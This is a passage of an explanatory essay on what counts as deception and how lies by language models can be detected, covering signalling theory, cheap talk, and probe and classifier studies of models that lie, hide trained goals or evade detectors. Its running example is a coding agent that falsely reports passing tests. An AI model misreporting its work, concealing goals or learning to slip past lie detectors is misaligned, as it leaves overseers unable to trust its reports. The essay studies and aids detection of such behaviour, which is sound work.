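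Suppose the males then adapt and respond to a flash with the correct probabilities, which are 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator if both always flash. A predator's flash now doubles the probability that the male assigns to a predator, which makes his beliefs more accurate. Fallis and Lewis accept that the flash is then sneaky but not deceptive, although the predator still lures and eats males.

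A comment below the essay describes a harder case. Someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be in the north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses want to help and give the right direction. The others want to hinder the search as much as possible, so they give the opposite one. The seeker knows all this. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker will give south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. The probability the seeker gives to the correct direction has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, but the seeker walks directly away from the object.

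The table shows what the two measures of inaccuracy imply. Each row gives the before and after figures for a reader who uses the odds rule correctly, given what they know about senders.

| Signal and actual state | Probability of the truth | Logarithmic measure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal in Game 1, from an amphibious female | 0.33 → 0.50 | 1.58 → 1.00 | 0.67 → 0.50 |
| Predator's flash, before males adapt | 0.17 → 0 | 2.58 → infinite | 1.06 → 2.00 |
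| Predator's flash, after males adapt | 0.17 → 0.33 | 2.58 → 1.58 | 1.06 → 0.89 |
| "South", when the object is in the north | 0.25 → 0.33 | 2.00 → 1.58 | 0.75 → 0.89 |

Fallis and Lewis don't choose between the measures, because both give the same result for their examples. They give different results for the seeker's case. The logarithmic measure depends only on the probability of north, which has risen. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, and having 2/3 on a single wrong answer gives a worse score than having 1/4 on each of three.

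Neither measure depends on what the seeker will do. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez suggests that a receiver may care more about having a distorted picture of the payoffs than of the probabilities. That seems right here, because "east" would also have been a false answer but would have sent the seeker less far off course.

Whether an output counts as misleading can also depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the coding agent falsely reports that a fix works. If the only two possibilities are that the fix works and that it doesn't, the report lowers the probability of the truth from 40% to 30%, so it misleads. But we could also distinguish failures that the agent admits from failures that it reports as successes. The truth is then that the agent has misreported a failure, which happens in 24% of all repairs and 30% of those it reports as successes. The same report now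 raises the probability of the truth, so by the same test it doesn't mislead.

This always happens if the states specify which signal the sender will send, because seeing the signal rules out all the states in which the sender would have sent something else. On the logarithmic measure, no signal could then mislead a reader who knew the sender's habits. The same issue arises with the firefly. The flash moves the adapted male towards the truth about whether a predator is there. But it also raises his probability that a mate is there from 1/3 to 2/3, which moves him away from the truth and draws him in.

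It therefore seems best to say that a signal misleads someone about a particular question. For the developer, that question is usually whether the fix works, not whether the agent is in a state in which it misreports.

### Meaning from common interest

Choosing a question helps to decide whether a reader has been misled, but it doesn't explain why the predator's flash seems false. Skyrms and Barrett explain this by separating a signal's meaning from the information it carries. They define the meaning by how sender and receiver use the signal only in contexts where both want the same thing. *Photinus* females and males both gain from finding each other, so the flash means roughly "I am a receptive *Photinus* female", which is false when a predator sends it.

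If every use of the flash counted toward its meaning, the flash would mean "receptive female or hungry predator", and no firefly could send it falsely. We don't treat human words that way. "Wolf" doesn't get its meaning from the boy who cried wolf, and wouldn't even if false cries outnumbered true ones. Most uses of the name "Louis Vuitton" may come from sellers of plastic imitations, but those uses don't determine what the name means.

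Skyrms and Barrett also explain that false signals work better when the receiver can't tell what kind of sender they come from. A buyer who knows that they are talking to a used-car salesman can ignore what he says about the car, but a male firefly can't tell which kind of female is flashing. Other receivers can partly tell. In an experiment with capuchin monkeys, subordinate monkeys sometimes gave false predator alarms to get at pieces of banana that researchers had put on platforms. Nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time, and when they did, the caller usually got more food.

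On this account, "the bug is fixed" gets its meaning from how people use the sentence when they want each other to know the truth. It keeps that meaning when an agent writes it after a failed repair, even if such false reports become very common and every developer allows for them. So a report can be false without making the reader's beliefs less accurate.

The account applies only where there are contexts of common interest in which a pattern of use has developed, as Skyrms and Barrett accept. Jonathan Birch proposed a different rule that would still apply without such contexts. He takes a signal's meaning from the nearest possible system in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest such system may be far from the actual one. Suppose senders use signal A for states 1 and 2, and use signals B and C interchangeably for state 3, B 49% of the time and C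 51%. Birch's rule may then imply that B means state 2, although nobody has ever used it for state 2. It seems better to say that B and C both mean state 3.

In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis revise their earlier view of the firefly and offer an account of a signal's content under which mimicry does mislead its victims. *Deception as mimicry* treats deception in general as a kind of mimicry, perhaps even in plants and bacteria. This fits the coding agent's false reports quite well, since they mislead by being indistinguishable from true ones.

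### Deception in a fair system

All these definitions assess signals one at a time. Martínez thinks this is a mistake, because sender and receiver build a system of signals together, and each signal has a use only as part of that system. He returns to Game 1 and imagines a neutral designer who wants to serve both sexes.

The arrangement that suits females best gives them an average of 10 and males 8.67. The one that suits males best gives them 10 and females 4.67. The designer chooses a compromise exactly halfway between these, with 7.33 for females and 9.33 for males, using these rules:

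- Terrestrial females signal "land" 30% of the time and "beach" 70% of the time.
- Amphibious females signal "water" 70% of the time and "beach" 30% of the time.
- Aquatic females always signal "water".
- Males go wherever the signal directs them.

When an amphibious female signals "beach", the probability that she is amphibious falls from 33% to 30%, so the signal is misleading by Skyrms's definition and by the measures that Fallis and Lewis discuss. It also raises her payoff from 2 to 10 and lowers the male's by 2, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's definition, even though the designer chose the system because it was fair.

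Martínez concludes that it is wrong to call such signals manipulative without looking at the whole system. A receiver can also pressure a sender by refusing to perform certain acts. In the arrangement that suits males best, they never go to the beach. He argues that if females manipulate males in the other arrangement, then males manipulate females in this one.

*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts much of this but defends a distinction between signals that help the receiver see what matters for a decision and signals designed to control the decision. Its example is a public health agency that advises people against buying masks because it wants to save the supply for doctors. The advice may lead to a good result, but it isn't meant to inform people about how to avoid disease. A commenter adds that the agency will lose some of its influence the next time it gives advice, an effect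 that a model of a single exchange leaves out.

The designer's compromise is also unstable. Amphibious females would gain by signalling "beach" more often, so without someone to enforce the rules, the system would drift towards the arrangement that suits females. But companies can design and enforce rules for an AI system. Suppose a developer and a company agree that an agent will write "no problems found" even when it finds trivial warnings, to keep its reports short. When there is a trivial warning, the message misleads the developer by making them slightly less likely to expect one, but they agreed to this arrangement. Martínez's example shows that calling a signal deceptive in the functional sense doesn't settle whether anyone has done something wrong.

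### Definitions for AI systems

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted a definition from research on animal signals so that they could discuss deceptive AI without first deciding whether a system has intentions. An AI system deceives a person, on their definition, if three conditions hold:

1. The person registers something, Y, from the system. Y can include the system's withholding a signal.
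2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

Suppose the agent reports "all tests pass" when some fail, and the developer accepts the work, as would be appropriate if the tests had passed. If acceptance counts as a benefit to the agent, the agent has deceived the developer. The clause about withholding covers an agent that doesn't mention its failed tests, at least if the developer reasonably takes silence to mean that no tests failed. Kenton and colleagues added this clause because people expect an AI system to cooperate with them, whereas biologists often study animals that are competing. The definition also covers white lies, since it doesn't require the deceived person to suffer.

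A benefit to the system could mean a lower loss or higher reward in training. It could also mean success at some other objective, which researchers would have to infer from how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations. Kenton and colleagues require a benefit to separate deception from error. They hope developers can reduce deception by changing what they reward, whereas errors have too many causes for a single remedy.

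The condition may not separate them well in practice. Suppose a faulty test program prints "43 passed" when two tests have failed. The agent repeats this, the developer accepts the work, and the agent's training would have rewarded that result. All three conditions hold, though the agent has only passed on someone else's mistake. Fallis and Lewis's stricter idea of benefit would help, because it requires that the reward explain why the agent produces such reports, and here the explanation is the faulty program.

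Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, drops the benefit condition. He thinks that equating benefit with the training objective is too narrow, while inferring a system's objectives from its behaviour brings back the difficulties of attributing desires to machines. If a system can persuade people to buy a harmful product, it is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He therefore defines deception by its effect on people:

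- **Deceptive statement:** one that tends to move a person's beliefs about a question further from the beliefs they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
- **Semi-ideal conditions:** the person has been presented with all the available information that is relevant to the question, and has had adequate time to think about it.

Suppose the developer thinks the fix has a 60% chance of working, but would say 20% after seeing all the evidence. A report that raises the estimate to 70% is deceptive. A report can also move the estimate in the right direction but too far. If all the evidence would support 70%, a report that raises the estimate from 60% to 95% increases the error from 10 percentage points to 25.

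The standard is what the person would believe after seeing everything, not the truth or the best interpretation of the evidence. Tarsney chooses this standard to avoid giving developers or regulators a reason to build systems that deceive people for their own good. For example, a system designed to give people rational beliefs might hide a vaccine's side effects because it predicted that they would overreact. On his definition, hiding them would be deceptive if it kept people from believing what they would if they saw everything.

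Under Tarsney's definition, a true output can be deceptive if all the available evidence is wrong, while a false output that agrees with that evidence isn't deceptive. An honest mistake is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs the wrong way, so the term covers much of what others would just call misleading. By "available information", Tarsney means what humanity can consult, such as records on the public internet. For a report about private code, it would have to include the agent's log and the results of any tests the developer could run.

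One advantage of Tarsney's definition is that researchers could, in principle, apply it by experiment, comparing people's initial beliefs, their beliefs after reading an output, and their beliefs after a thorough investigation. He estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take thousands of hours of human work. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context, although those systems would need checking too.

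He defines manipulation in the same way, with choices in place of beliefs. This definition covers the seeker's case even though the probability of north has risen, because the seeker would not endorse walking south if they saw all the evidence.

### Deception as expected misinformation

An output could also count as deceptive because of the effect its producer expects. On this view, Alice deceives Bob with a statement if she expects it to make him more surprised to learn the truth, as she understands the truth. In symbols, the statement s is deceptive if

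E[log₂(1 / p(ω | s))] > E[log₂(1 / p(ω))]

Here ω is the actual state of the world and p is the probability Bob assigns to it. E is the average under Alice's probabilities for what the world is like and what Bob thinks. The formula is the logarithmic measure of inaccuracy again, calculated from the sender's point of view.

Suppose the coding agent in some sense predicts that "the bug is fixed" will raise the developer's estimate from 60% to 70%. If the agent gives the fix only a 20% chance of having worked, the developer's expected surprise rises from about 1.2 bits to 1.5, so the report is deceptive. If the agent gives it a 90% chance, the expected surprise falls from about 0.8 bits to 0.6. An agent that is more than about 65% confident isn't deceiving the developer, even if the bug is still there.

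Alice can expect to move Bob's beliefs further from hers without deceiving him, so that expectation doesn't work as a simpler definition of deception. For example, a patient with strange heart problems might describe the symptoms to a cardiologist, expecting the cardiologist to become confident in some diagnosis that the patient currently thinks unlikely. Their beliefs will move apart, but the patient isn't deceiving the cardiologist.

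Suppose there are ten possible conditions, and both people initially give each a 10% probability. The patient expects the cardiologist to give 90% to the correct one after hearing the symptoms. The difference between their beliefs, measured in the usual way, will grow from 0 to about 2.5 bits, but the cardiologist's expected surprise at the truth will fall from 3.3 bits to less than 0.2. The formula allows for this because the patient expects the cardiologist's opinion to depend on what is actually wrong.

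This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A statement could meet the condition even if the system chose it to get a person to do something, without considering whether it was true. But the definition does require the system to estimate the truth and the reader's beliefs, and to use those estimates to choose its output. Even this may be hard to establish for a coding agent.

### Whether every output is deceptive

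Any definition on which knowingly giving someone misleading information is enough for deception is open to the objection that it is too broad. Almost every output will move some reader away from the truth about something. If a coding agent correctly reports that it fixed a bug in the payment code, a developer may wrongly infer that the payment code was badly written, or that the rest of the program is fine. A very capable system could predict many of these mistakes, so under such a definition it would be deceiving people whatever it said. A definition that required the system to mislead people about everything would be too narrow, because nothing would count as deception.

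Tarsney's definition partly avoids this by specifying a question. The agent's report may be deceptive about the quality of the payment code but not about whether the bug is gone. Someone still has to decide which questions matter. Expected misinformation can be measured over the whole state of the world to avoid that choice, but gains on some questions then offset losses on others, so a long report could hide a serious deception. Suppose the report brings the developer one bit closer to the truth on each of ten unrelated minor details, and two bits further away on whether the code is safe to release. The total is an improvement of eight bits, but the developer may still release code that they should have held back.

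For a coding agent, the question can reasonably be chosen based on the developer's decision. A report that misleads the developer about whether to release the code is much worse than one that misleads them about who wrote it badly. General-purpose assistants have many users making different decisions, so it is less clear which questions to list.

Suppose two teachers give a student the same simplified theory, which is wrong in several ways. One is preparing the student for a better theory next year, and the other wants the student to stay ignorant. Both teachers can predict how the student's beliefs will change, and the changes are the same on every question, so choosing a particular question doesn't distinguish the two cases. Most people would say that only the second teacher is deceiving the student, which suggests that our ordinary idea of deception depends on the speaker's motive.

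Kenton and colleagues could try to distinguish the teachers by asking who benefits from the student's mistake. But suppose the teacher is a language model that was rewarded in training for explanations students liked. The model gets the same reward whether students like the simple theory because it helps them learn or because it leaves out the parts they would find difficult.

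## What a reader can learn from a source that may be lying

A developer who knew about the reversal could work out the truth from every message sent by the agent that was always wrong. But few sources are that consistent, and a developer rarely knows exactly how often a particular one lies.

### A source that reverses yes and no

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely, and reverses the true answer with probability e. Each answer then carries 1 − H(e) bits of information, where the entropy H(e) measures the reader's uncertainty about whether the source reversed that answer.

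| Share of answers reversed (e) | Bits per answer | What an informed reader should conclude from "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | Certainly yes |
| 10% | 0.53 | Yes, with 90% probability |
| 50% | 0 | Nothing |
| 90% | 0.53 | No, with 90% probability |
| 100% | 1 | Certainly no |

A source that lies half the time is the least useful. A source that lies 90% of the time is as useful as one that lies 10% of the time, because the reader can reverse its answers.

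This works so well only because there are two possible answers. If the developer asks which of ten files contains a bug, a truthful answer provides 3.32 bits. If the source always names one of the nine wrong files at random, the developer can rule out only the named file, which provides 0.15 bits.

The reader also has to know e. Suppose the developer thinks that a source is equally likely to reverse 10% or 90% of its answers. On average half of its answers will be wrong, so a single answer carries no information, even though either kind of source would be quite informative to someone who knew which kind it was. To learn which kind it is, the developer can ask a control question, one whose answer they already know. If the source answers wrongly, the probability that it is the 90% kind rises from 50% to 90%, and its next answer carries about 0.32 bits. After two wrong answers to control questions,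 the next answer carries about 0.50 bits. This method assumes that the source treats control questions like any others, but a model that recognises tests may not.

### When the source adapts to the reader

If a source misleads by reversing its answers, and the reader notices and starts reversing them back, the source would do better to start telling the truth, because the reader would then turn its true answers into false ones.

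*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models a large population of senders and receivers. Each sender sees the result of a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely, and a receiver decides whether to believe the report. Senders gain when receivers get the result wrong, and receivers gain when they get it right. Over time, each group copies its more successful members. Lying spreads while more than half of receivers believe the reports, and belief declines while more than half of senders lie. The shares of liars and believers keep cycling around one half.

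At most points in the cycle the share of liars isn't exactly one half, so a receiver who knew the current share could still learn something. But relying on an old record could be worse than guessing, because the record might come from a period when most senders were honest.

In smaller simulated populations, the cycling soon stopped, and all senders used one strategy and all receivers used one. The side with more at stake was more likely to lose, apparently because it changed faster and the slower side could exploit the strategy it settled on. In this model nobody tries a strategy that has died out, so real populations might not get stuck like this.

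### A few liars among honest speakers

Sources usually differ in their motives. A comment below *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* imagines a population in which 49% of people are good and truthful, 49% are bad and truthful, and 2% are bad and lie. You ask a random person whether they are good, and they say yes.

| Kind of person | Before the answer | After "I am good" |
|---|---|---|
| Good and truthful | 49% | 96.1% |
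| Bad and truthful | 49% | 0% |
| Bad and lying | 2% | 3.9% |

Out of 100 people, 51 would give this answer, and 49 of those 51 are good. The answer nearly doubles both the probability that you are talking to a liar and the probability that you are talking to a good person.

The commenter objected to the idea that a lie has no effect once listeners allow for it. You knew exactly how common liars were and reasoned correctly, but if this person is a liar, they have still succeeded in lowering your estimate of the chance that they are bad from 51% to 3.9%.

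Another commenter replied that bad people who cared only about results would all lie. Everyone would then claim to be good, so the claim would leave the probability that the speaker is good at 49%. If only half of the bad people lied, the claim would raise it to about 66%. The claim is therefore informative only because some bad people are unwilling or unable to lie.

"I am bad" is conclusive in all of these versions, because no good person would say it. A model's confession to a hidden goal is less conclusive, because models sometimes confess falsely. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model with no known hidden objective, 22 questions about its objectives and training. It gave false confessions in answer to four of them, including a plain "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective.

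### Cheap talk

Many senders share some but not all of their readers' interests. For example, a coding agent trained on user ratings may share most of the developer's interests but gain a little if its work looks better than it is. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of situation, now called cheap talk, in 1982. In cheap talk, a message affects the sender and receiver only through what the receiver does in response, so lying carries no penalty in itself.

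In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, restated in terms of the agent, the quality of the agent's work is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The developer wants to estimate this number correctly, while the agent wants the estimate to be 1/20 too high. Each loses the square of the difference between the estimate and the one they want.

Exact reports can't survive. If the developer believed them, an agent with work of quality 0.40 would report 0.45. The developer would learn to subtract 0.05, so the agent would report 0.50, and so on. But three vague messages can survive:

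| Message | Actual quality | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 0.07 |
| "Fair" | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 0.30 |
| "Good" | 7/15 to 1 | 0.73 |

An agent whose work has a quality of 0.10 would like the developer to estimate 0.15. Reporting "poor" leads to an estimate about 0.08 below that target, while reporting "fair" leads to one 0.15 above it. The agent therefore does better by truthfully reporting "poor", because a small exaggeration would help it but only large ones are available.

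The boundaries are the points where the agent doesn't care which of two messages it sends. At 2/15, for instance, it wants an estimate of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.30. The categories get wider towards the top because the agent always wants to exaggerate upwards, so praise is vaguer than criticism. Even so, these three words reduce the developer's typical error (the root mean square) from 0.29 to 0.13.

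With a bias of b, an arrangement with n messages is possible only if

2n(n − 1)b < 1

A bias of 1/100 allows up to seven messages, and a bias of 1/4 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing. Shared interests make useful communication possible here but don't guarantee it, because there is always a stable arrangement in which the developer ignores every message and the agent has no reason to make its messages informative.

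If the source's and the reader's interests are completely opposed, the reader can only ignore the messages. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) describes a company that protects its network with honeypots, decoy computers that record attacks. The company can describe any machine as real or as a decoy. It wants attackers to attack the decoys and leave the real machines alone, and attackers want the reverse. In the stable arrangements the paper describes, the company gives every machine the same description, and the attacker considers only how common decoys are. In one numerical example, the company's results improve sharply when the share of decoys rises from 40% to 41%, because attacking is no longer worthwhile.

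### Whether these assumptions fit a trained model

Cheap talk requires a sender who knows the truth. An agent that never ran the tests may have no private knowledge to conceal, and it may say "good" out of a habit of ending reports that way.

The receiver also has to know how biased the sender is. A developer who doesn't know whether an agent's bias is closer to 1/100 or 1/4 can't tell whether "good" is one of seven meaningful grades or carries no information. A single number may not even be able to describe the bias, since training may reward exaggeration about tests but not about deadlines.

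In the models discussed so far, the sender also responds to the receiver. Developers usually leave an AI's internal settings fixed between versions, so the same version won't begin to exaggerate more because one reader starts discounting its reports. It behaves more like the source with a fixed e, which a reader can measure. But the company may train the next version on users' reactions, which could have much the same effect as a sender adapting. An AI that can infer from a conversation what its reader suspects may adapt sooner.

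Skyrms's work on selection and learning showed that the theory doesn't require the agent to have a deliberate strategy. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a paper on the signals companies send about their AI systems, Rosenstock (2023) warns that thinking only about strategy encourages people to equate what a signal means with what its sender intends.

But the theory mostly gives limits on what reports could convey, and a developer needs to know what they do convey. One alternative is to look for signs that a particular answer is a lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds an imperfect lie detector to a cheap-talk game in which the sender and receiver have opposed interests. A detector that raises alarms at random leaves the game unchanged, while a perfect one makes it equivalent to a game with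 verifiable claims. Between these extremes, detectors designed to catch more lies encourage more honesty than detectors designed to raise fewer false alarms. Deceptive senders sometimes do better when the detector is more accurate, possibly because receivers have more faith in a message that has passed a good detector.

### Whether lies leave traces

An early attempt at a lie detector for language models used only the model's answers. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) counted a false answer as a lie if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This definition excludes errors from ignorance but doesn't require an intention to deceive.

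After each possible lie, they asked the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to it, starting each question from the same point in the conversation. Some of their 48 questions were about lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong. Others were factual, and some were close to nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. A simple statistical classifier then estimated from the pattern of answers the probability that the earlier answer was a lie.

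The researchers trained the classifier only on GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie about facts. It also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on answers that flattered a user's mistaken opinion, and on lies in a simulated sales conversation. The researchers had not expected this and did not fully understand why it happened.

Researchers often score detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Cooney and colleagues report that the 2023 detector scored 0.76 on lies that served a goal.

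Later detectors mostly use a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a property, such as lying, from these numbers. Apollo Research published a well-known probe in 2025 that reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the alarm threshold using individual tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught in one set of role-playing examples fell from 96% to 73.2%.

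They then compared several detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first, they told 31 models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. For the second, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to conceal something. One version, for example, treated every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

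The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Random guessing would score 0.50 on average.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A new probe, applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

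The detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were instructed, but two of them did little or no better than guessing on trained lies. Apollo Research's probe still usually scored trained lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its threshold, chosen to flag 1% of ordinary answers, was no longer suited to separating them.

A fourth detector, another model called GPT-5.5 Pro, did better, scoring 0.82 on the trained lies. It read the working text as well as the answer, which gave it an advantage because the researchers had kept only examples in which the working text revealed the hidden belief.

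### New kinds of lie

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built a collection called Liars' Bench to test whether lie detectors work across different kinds of lie. They found that existing detectors were often close to chance. Liars' Bench has since become a common test. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a month-long competition in July 2026 in which 19 teams built detectors for a leaderboard inspired by it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that Liars' Bench doesn't contain every kind of lie for every model, which makes some comparisons impossible.

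*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a simple probe on a Mistral model. In one set of examples, the model followed instructions to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on this set and caught 99% of the lies. In another set, the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous when users asked. The probe had an AUROC of 0.13 on that set and caught almost none of the lies.

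An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than chance. The probe gave the honest answer the higher score 87% of the time, like a source that reverses most of its answers. Someone who knew this could reverse the scores and have a fairly good detector. But they would have to know which kind of lie they were dealing with, since reversing the scores would ruin the detector for the first kind. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe on examples from the second set, with a follow-up question added, it scored 0.95 on the rest of that set. So the activations differed between lies and honest answers, though the probe may just have learned to recognise denials.

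*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing 2,000 probes. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results improved it by 0.108. Probes matched to a kind of deception often did better than the standard probe on artificial examples where the kind was known in advance, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar kind wouldn't know which probe to choose.

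Training the model itself as a detector has run into the same difficulty. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 situations designed to produce lies. They used half the kinds of lie to train Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, hardly better than asking the model without this training. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training.

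Whether a detector worked on a new kind of lie seemed to depend on how similar the lies looked. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but one trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their detectors learned the typical form of each situation rather than what lies have in common. Another possible explanation is that some examples weren't really lies, since a review changed about a quarter of the labels.

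*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and most encouraging result so far. It argues that earlier probes were trained on data with too little variety and used too few of the activations. The researchers assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a statement that contradicts a fact established earlier, and many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false "yes" or "no". The largest of the new probes combines activations from many tokens and six layers of the network, whereas earlier probes often used only one layer.

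The researchers tested the probe on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and the researchers removed the working text so that a reader could not tell from the conversations which denial was false. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting.

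This is good evidence that the earlier failures were not inevitable, since the training data contained few lies of this kind. But other researchers had created the hidden goal deliberately, and nobody knows whether a goal that arose by accident would leave similar traces. Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed their probes to detect only statements that the model represents as false, not reports that mislead a developer with carefully chosen true statements.

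### What an alarm is worth

When the detector raises an alarm, the probability that the answer is a lie depends on how common lies are, just as the reliability of a positive drug test depends on how many athletes take drugs. The table shows the probability of a lie after an alarm, using two of the measured hit rates and false-alarm rates.

| Share of answers that are lies | Catches 73.2%, with 1% false alarms | Catches 94%, with 3% false alarms | Unable to recognise this kind of lie |
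|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 24% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 78% | 10% |

If lies are rare, most alarms are false, even with a good detector. The second detector catches more lies than the first, but its alarms are weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 31, compared with 73 for the first. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show which detector is better.

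The absence of an alarm is also evidence, and the correction to Apollo Research's figures matters more here. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie. An alarm makes a lie 91% likely at the original hit rate of 96%, and 89% likely at the corrected rate of 73.2%. Without an alarm, the probability of a lie is 0.4% at the original rate and 2.9% at the corrected one, so a developer who trusted the original figure would have been far too confident in the answers that raised no alarm.

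Even a perfect lie detector would be of limited use with the coding agent, because it would miss honest mistakes. The agent reports success on 81 of 100 repairs, and 24 of those reports are false. Suppose that six of the 24 are lies and 18 are mistakes. The detector would flag only the six lies, so the probability that a fix works, given an unflagged report of success, would be 76% (57 of 75), up from 70% (57 of 81) without the detector. Running the developer's own tests would be much more useful, because they can catch both mistakes and lies.

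Detectors seem most useful for deciding what to check. Suppose 100 answers out of 10,000 are lies. The first detector in the table would flag about 172 answers, 73 of them lies. Someone who investigated only the flagged answers would find nearly three-quarters of the lies while examining less than 2% of the answers. Cooney and colleagues call this use the "weak hope" for lie detection and think it plausible. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could justify a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with 95% confidence, and they consider this well out of reach.

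Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would deny it. If the model denies it and the second detector raises no alarm, that probability falls to about 1.5%, assuming the detector would catch 94% of lies about this particular goal. Under that assumption, the result looks like enough for the strong hope. If the detector can't recognise that kind of lie, the probability is still 20%. Asking again wouldn't help much, since the detector would probably miss the same lie each time.

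Developers could also use a lie detector to train models to lie less. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines what happens when a detector helps to label the training data. The resulting model can be honest, or it can still deceive but no longer trigger the detector. Either model would trigger the detector less often, so a developer would need another test to tell them apart. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried to make models more honest as well as to detect their lies. Training on general examples that discourage deception and giving the model prompts that encourage honesty worked best.

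## Why intent is hard to infer from content

Developers who want to detect lies, or train models not to tell them, have to decide which false outputs count as lies. Suppose the coding agent reports "the bug is fixed and all tests pass", and the developer runs the tests and finds that test 12 fails. The report is false, and it misled the developer about whether to release the code. Whether it was a lie depends on why the agent produced it, and the sentence fits at least five explanations:

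- **Error:** the agent ran the tests but misread the results, or ran them on an old copy of the code.
- **Guess:** the agent never ran the tests, and nothing in its network represents them as having passed or failed. It produced a sentence that usually ends a repair.
- **Instruction or role:** a hidden instruction requires a success message, or the conversation has led the model to write as a character who would send one.
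- **Habit:** training rewarded success reports so often that the agent writes them whatever the results are.
- **Lie:** the agent represents test 12 as failing, and reports success so that the developer will believe otherwise.

If the sentence is equally probable under all five explanations, the developer can't learn from it which one is right. Suppose 100 false reports consist of 35 errors, 20 guesses, 5 instructed messages, 30 habits and 10 lies. A developer who knows only that a report is false should put the probability of a lie at 10%. More detail in the report might change this a little. An invented list of 43 test results would be hard to explain as a misreading, but it could still come from a guess, a habit or a lie.

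The developer can learn more by changing the conditions and seeing whether the agent makes the false report again. In an ideal case, the five explanations predict the following:

| Explanation | Show the agent the failed result just before it reports | Ask for details of the test run in several fresh sessions | Remove the instruction or role | Convince the agent that nobody will rely on the report |
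|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Stops | Same details | Continues | Continues |
| Guess | Stops | Details vary | Continues | Continues |
| Instruction or role | Continues | Either | Stops | Continues |
| Habit | Continues | Either | Continues | Continues |
| Lie | Continues | Either | Continues | Stops |

Showing the agent the failed result separates errors and guesses from instructed messages, habits and lies. Asking for details separates an error from a guess, and removing the instruction separates an instructed message from a habit or a lie. Only the test in the last column separates a habit from a lie.

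Real tests would be less decisive, because an agent's outputs vary from one run to the next. Suppose that convincing the agent that nobody will rely on its report stops 80% of lies, but also stops 10% of other false reports. If the agent stops making the false report, the probability that it was a lie rises from 10% to 47% (8 cases in 17). If the developer has already excluded errors and guesses, the probability rises to about 70%.

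The explanations can also overlap. Training might reward whatever gets work accepted, producing an agent that reports success mainly when it internally represents the work as unfinished and the developer as likely to check. We could call that behavior a habit or a lie, and functional deception covers both because it requires only that misleading outputs persist because they bring a benefit or reward.

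### Aims and competence

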